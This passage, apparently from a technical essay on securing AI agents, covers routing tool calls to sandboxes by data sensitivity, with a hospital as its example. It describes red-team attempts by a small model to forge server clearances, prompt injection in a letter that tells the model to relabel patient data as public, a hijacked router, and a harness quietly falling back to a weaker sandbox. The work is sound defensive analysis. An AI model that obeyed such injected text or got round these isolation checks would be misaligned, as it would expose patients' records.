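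The word "attested" is misleading here. In a confidential container, the processor signs evidence of the software it has loaded. In Metere's system, an organisation signs a statement that it considers a server suitable. A program can check this statement, but the statement doesn't show where the server runs, what code it runs or whether its host can read its memory.

The single scale of levels is also too simple for the hospital, because location restrictions can't be ranked. "EU only" is neither higher nor lower than "Switzerland only". Metere's format allows extra markings, but the check compares only the levels.

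Metere had a small language model, Llama 3.2, try to get past the checks. It produced 27,025 different tool names that weren't on the list and 14,378 forged clearances, and the system refused every one without contacting the network. The large counts add little evidence, because the system accepts only exact names and valid signatures. Trying even a hundred thousand wrong names would reveal nothing new, and a model without the signing key has practically no chance of forging a signature. A smaller set of attacks was more useful because it revealed that an earlier version would accept a valid clearance copied from one server to another. Metere fixed this by adding check 5.

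A clearance covers the whole server, so the hospital can't accept its search tool at one level and its upload tool at another. If a signing key leaks, nobody can revoke a clearance early. An admitted server can also later change what a permitted tool does.

The larger problem is that public MCP servers don't publish these documents. For Google's Gmail server, Enclawed currently skips the clearance check and relies mainly on the list of permitted tools, along with a locally signed description of the connection.

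### What existing systems choose for themselves

Few published systems choose an environment for each call. Most use a fixed environment and change the permissions inside it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable agent skills, treats it as an open design question whether each skill should get its own sandbox, all skills in a session should share one, or the sandbox should depend on how much the user trusts the skill.

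| System | What it varies | Who or what decides |
| :- | :- | :- |
| *Steerability via constraints* | Virtual machine or container | Whether the user and agent need the GPU |
| AWS's guide | gVisor or ordinary container | Whoever writes the claim |
| Agent Sandbox's example for Claude agents | Nothing; each session gets a sandbox from one pool | The developer, in the code |
| Sandlock | Files, connections and system calls, even during a run | The developer's rules and function |
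| AgentKernel | Permissions, according to where data came from | The system's policy |

The third row comes from Agent Sandbox's documentation, where a short program claims a sandbox for each new session and directly names the pool it comes from. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) finds the same split in coding agents. Codex-style agents run each task in its own cloud sandbox, while Claude Code lets the user choose how much it may do without asking.

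*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to labels that travel with data. It proposes a layer between agents and the operating system that marks untrusted text when it arrives and keeps the mark when the agent stores the text in memory. The layer then restricts what a tool may do, down to its system calls. It could stop the converter from using a poisoned file, but it doesn't move the converter to another machine, so it can't keep data secret from the host or run the converter in a different country.

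No controlled test of routing appears to exist. Such a test would run the same tasks and attacks with routing and with a single environment, then compare leaks, costs and wrongly refused tasks. Podala Narasimha's paper proposes a way to measure its framework but contains no measurements. The case for routing therefore depends on what researchers know about the separate environments and on the logic of the routing rule.

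A simple delivery test can pass even when a request reaches the wrong sandbox. In the example for Microsoft's cloud, each agent begins its reply with a user's name, which it takes from the request. The guide presents this as proof that Alice's request reached Alice's sandbox, but the reply would still begin with Alice's name if the router had sent her request to Bob's sandbox.

### Wrong labels and weak substitutes

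The routing rule depends on correct labels. If a clerk stores patient records in the folder for public leaflets, the harness will follow the rule and send them to Virginia. The hospital should attach labels where the data is stored, so that everything from the patient database counts as patient records, whichever tool retrieves it. Unlabeled data should get the strictest label, since people notice a needless refusal more readily than a leak.

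The model must not be able to loosen a label either. If the tool call had a field for sensitivity, a malicious letter could contain an instruction to write "public" in it. Podala Narasimha assumes that after a successful injection, the attacker controls every later choice of tool and every argument. On that assumption, ordinary code must set the label and the name of the pool. The short program in Agent Sandbox's documentation is safe in this respect because the pool's name is fixed, but this also means it can't choose a pool to suit the data.

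The harness could let the model make a label stricter, much as Progent lets a model narrow permissions without approval. But an attacker could use this to mark everything as secret and fill the hospital's confidential machines with trivial tasks, so each conversation should have a limit on how many of these machines it can use.

A task can also end up in a weaker environment by accident. If a pod specifies a runtime class that doesn't exist, the pod fails, which is safe. If it specifies no class, Kubernetes uses the default runtime, normally an ordinary container, without warning. An admission rule that requires a class prevents the second problem.

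Other protections can disappear just as quietly:

- Some Kubernetes clusters have no software to enforce network rules. Kubernetes warns that they accept the rules and ignore them.
- On versions 1.25 to 1.28, if an administrator has turned off a certain feature, the API server drops some of Agent Sandbox's own validation rules during installation.
- The test in AWS's guide uses gVisor where it can and an ordinary container where gVisor isn't available. It checks that permitted network calls work and forbidden ones don't, and that code runs. None of this involves the kernel, so a pass doesn't show that gVisor was there.

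The hospital should therefore test each protection by trying to break it, for example by connecting to a forbidden address from inside the sandbox.

Pressure to keep the service running causes a similar failure. If every confidential machine in Frankfurt is busy, a harness written for reliability may retry in an ordinary microVM, and the doctor will get an answer. The routing rule doesn't allow that retry, even if the task has to wait for a suitable environment.

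### Stale sandboxes and a hijacked router

An environment can also stop matching its description between the check and the run. Suppose the hospital finds a flaw in the converter and updates the template with a fixed image. The pool still holds sandboxes with the old one. By default, Kubernetes leaves them there until somebody claims or deletes them, so the next few patients' charts would go to the flawed version. A setting called `Recreate` replaces unclaimed sandboxes as soon as the template changes. Nothing replaces a sandbox that is already in use, so the hospital has to delete those itself. (Changes to the network rules do reach existing sandboxes, because all sandboxes from a template share one set of rules.)

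The data can change too. If the converter's microVM stays open for a whole conversation, it may receive an ordinary letter first and the chart ten minutes later. The harness therefore has to run the rule on every call and move the task to a new environment when its needs change.

The part of the harness that applies the rule becomes an obvious target, since an attacker who controls it can send any data anywhere. The router that delivers requests to sandboxes is also a target. The example for Microsoft's cloud puts its router on the public internet with no login. Its guide says this setup is only for demonstrations and warns that anyone who finds the router's address can reach every sandbox behind it. The example's client program can't yet send a login token, so a developer who wants to secure the router has to change the client as well.

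The hospital can make these parts less useful to an attacker. The program that applies the rule needs the labels but not the documents, so it never has to read text from a stranger. It should have permission to create claims but not to change templates, pools or admission rules. If an attacker takes it over anyway, the API server will still refuse a claim that pairs patient records with an ordinary pool, but only if the claim carries the right label, which the attacker could leave off.

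For the most sensitive data, a better protection is to ensure that a routing mistake can't expose the data. The harness should handle the patient analysis's output only in encrypted form, and the hospital's key broker should release the key only to a confidential container running an approved image. If the harness then sends the chart to a microVM in Virginia, by mistake or on an attacker's orders, the microVM can't decrypt it. The broker can also restrict location by approving only processors in Frankfurt, if the hospital trusts the provider about which ones are there.
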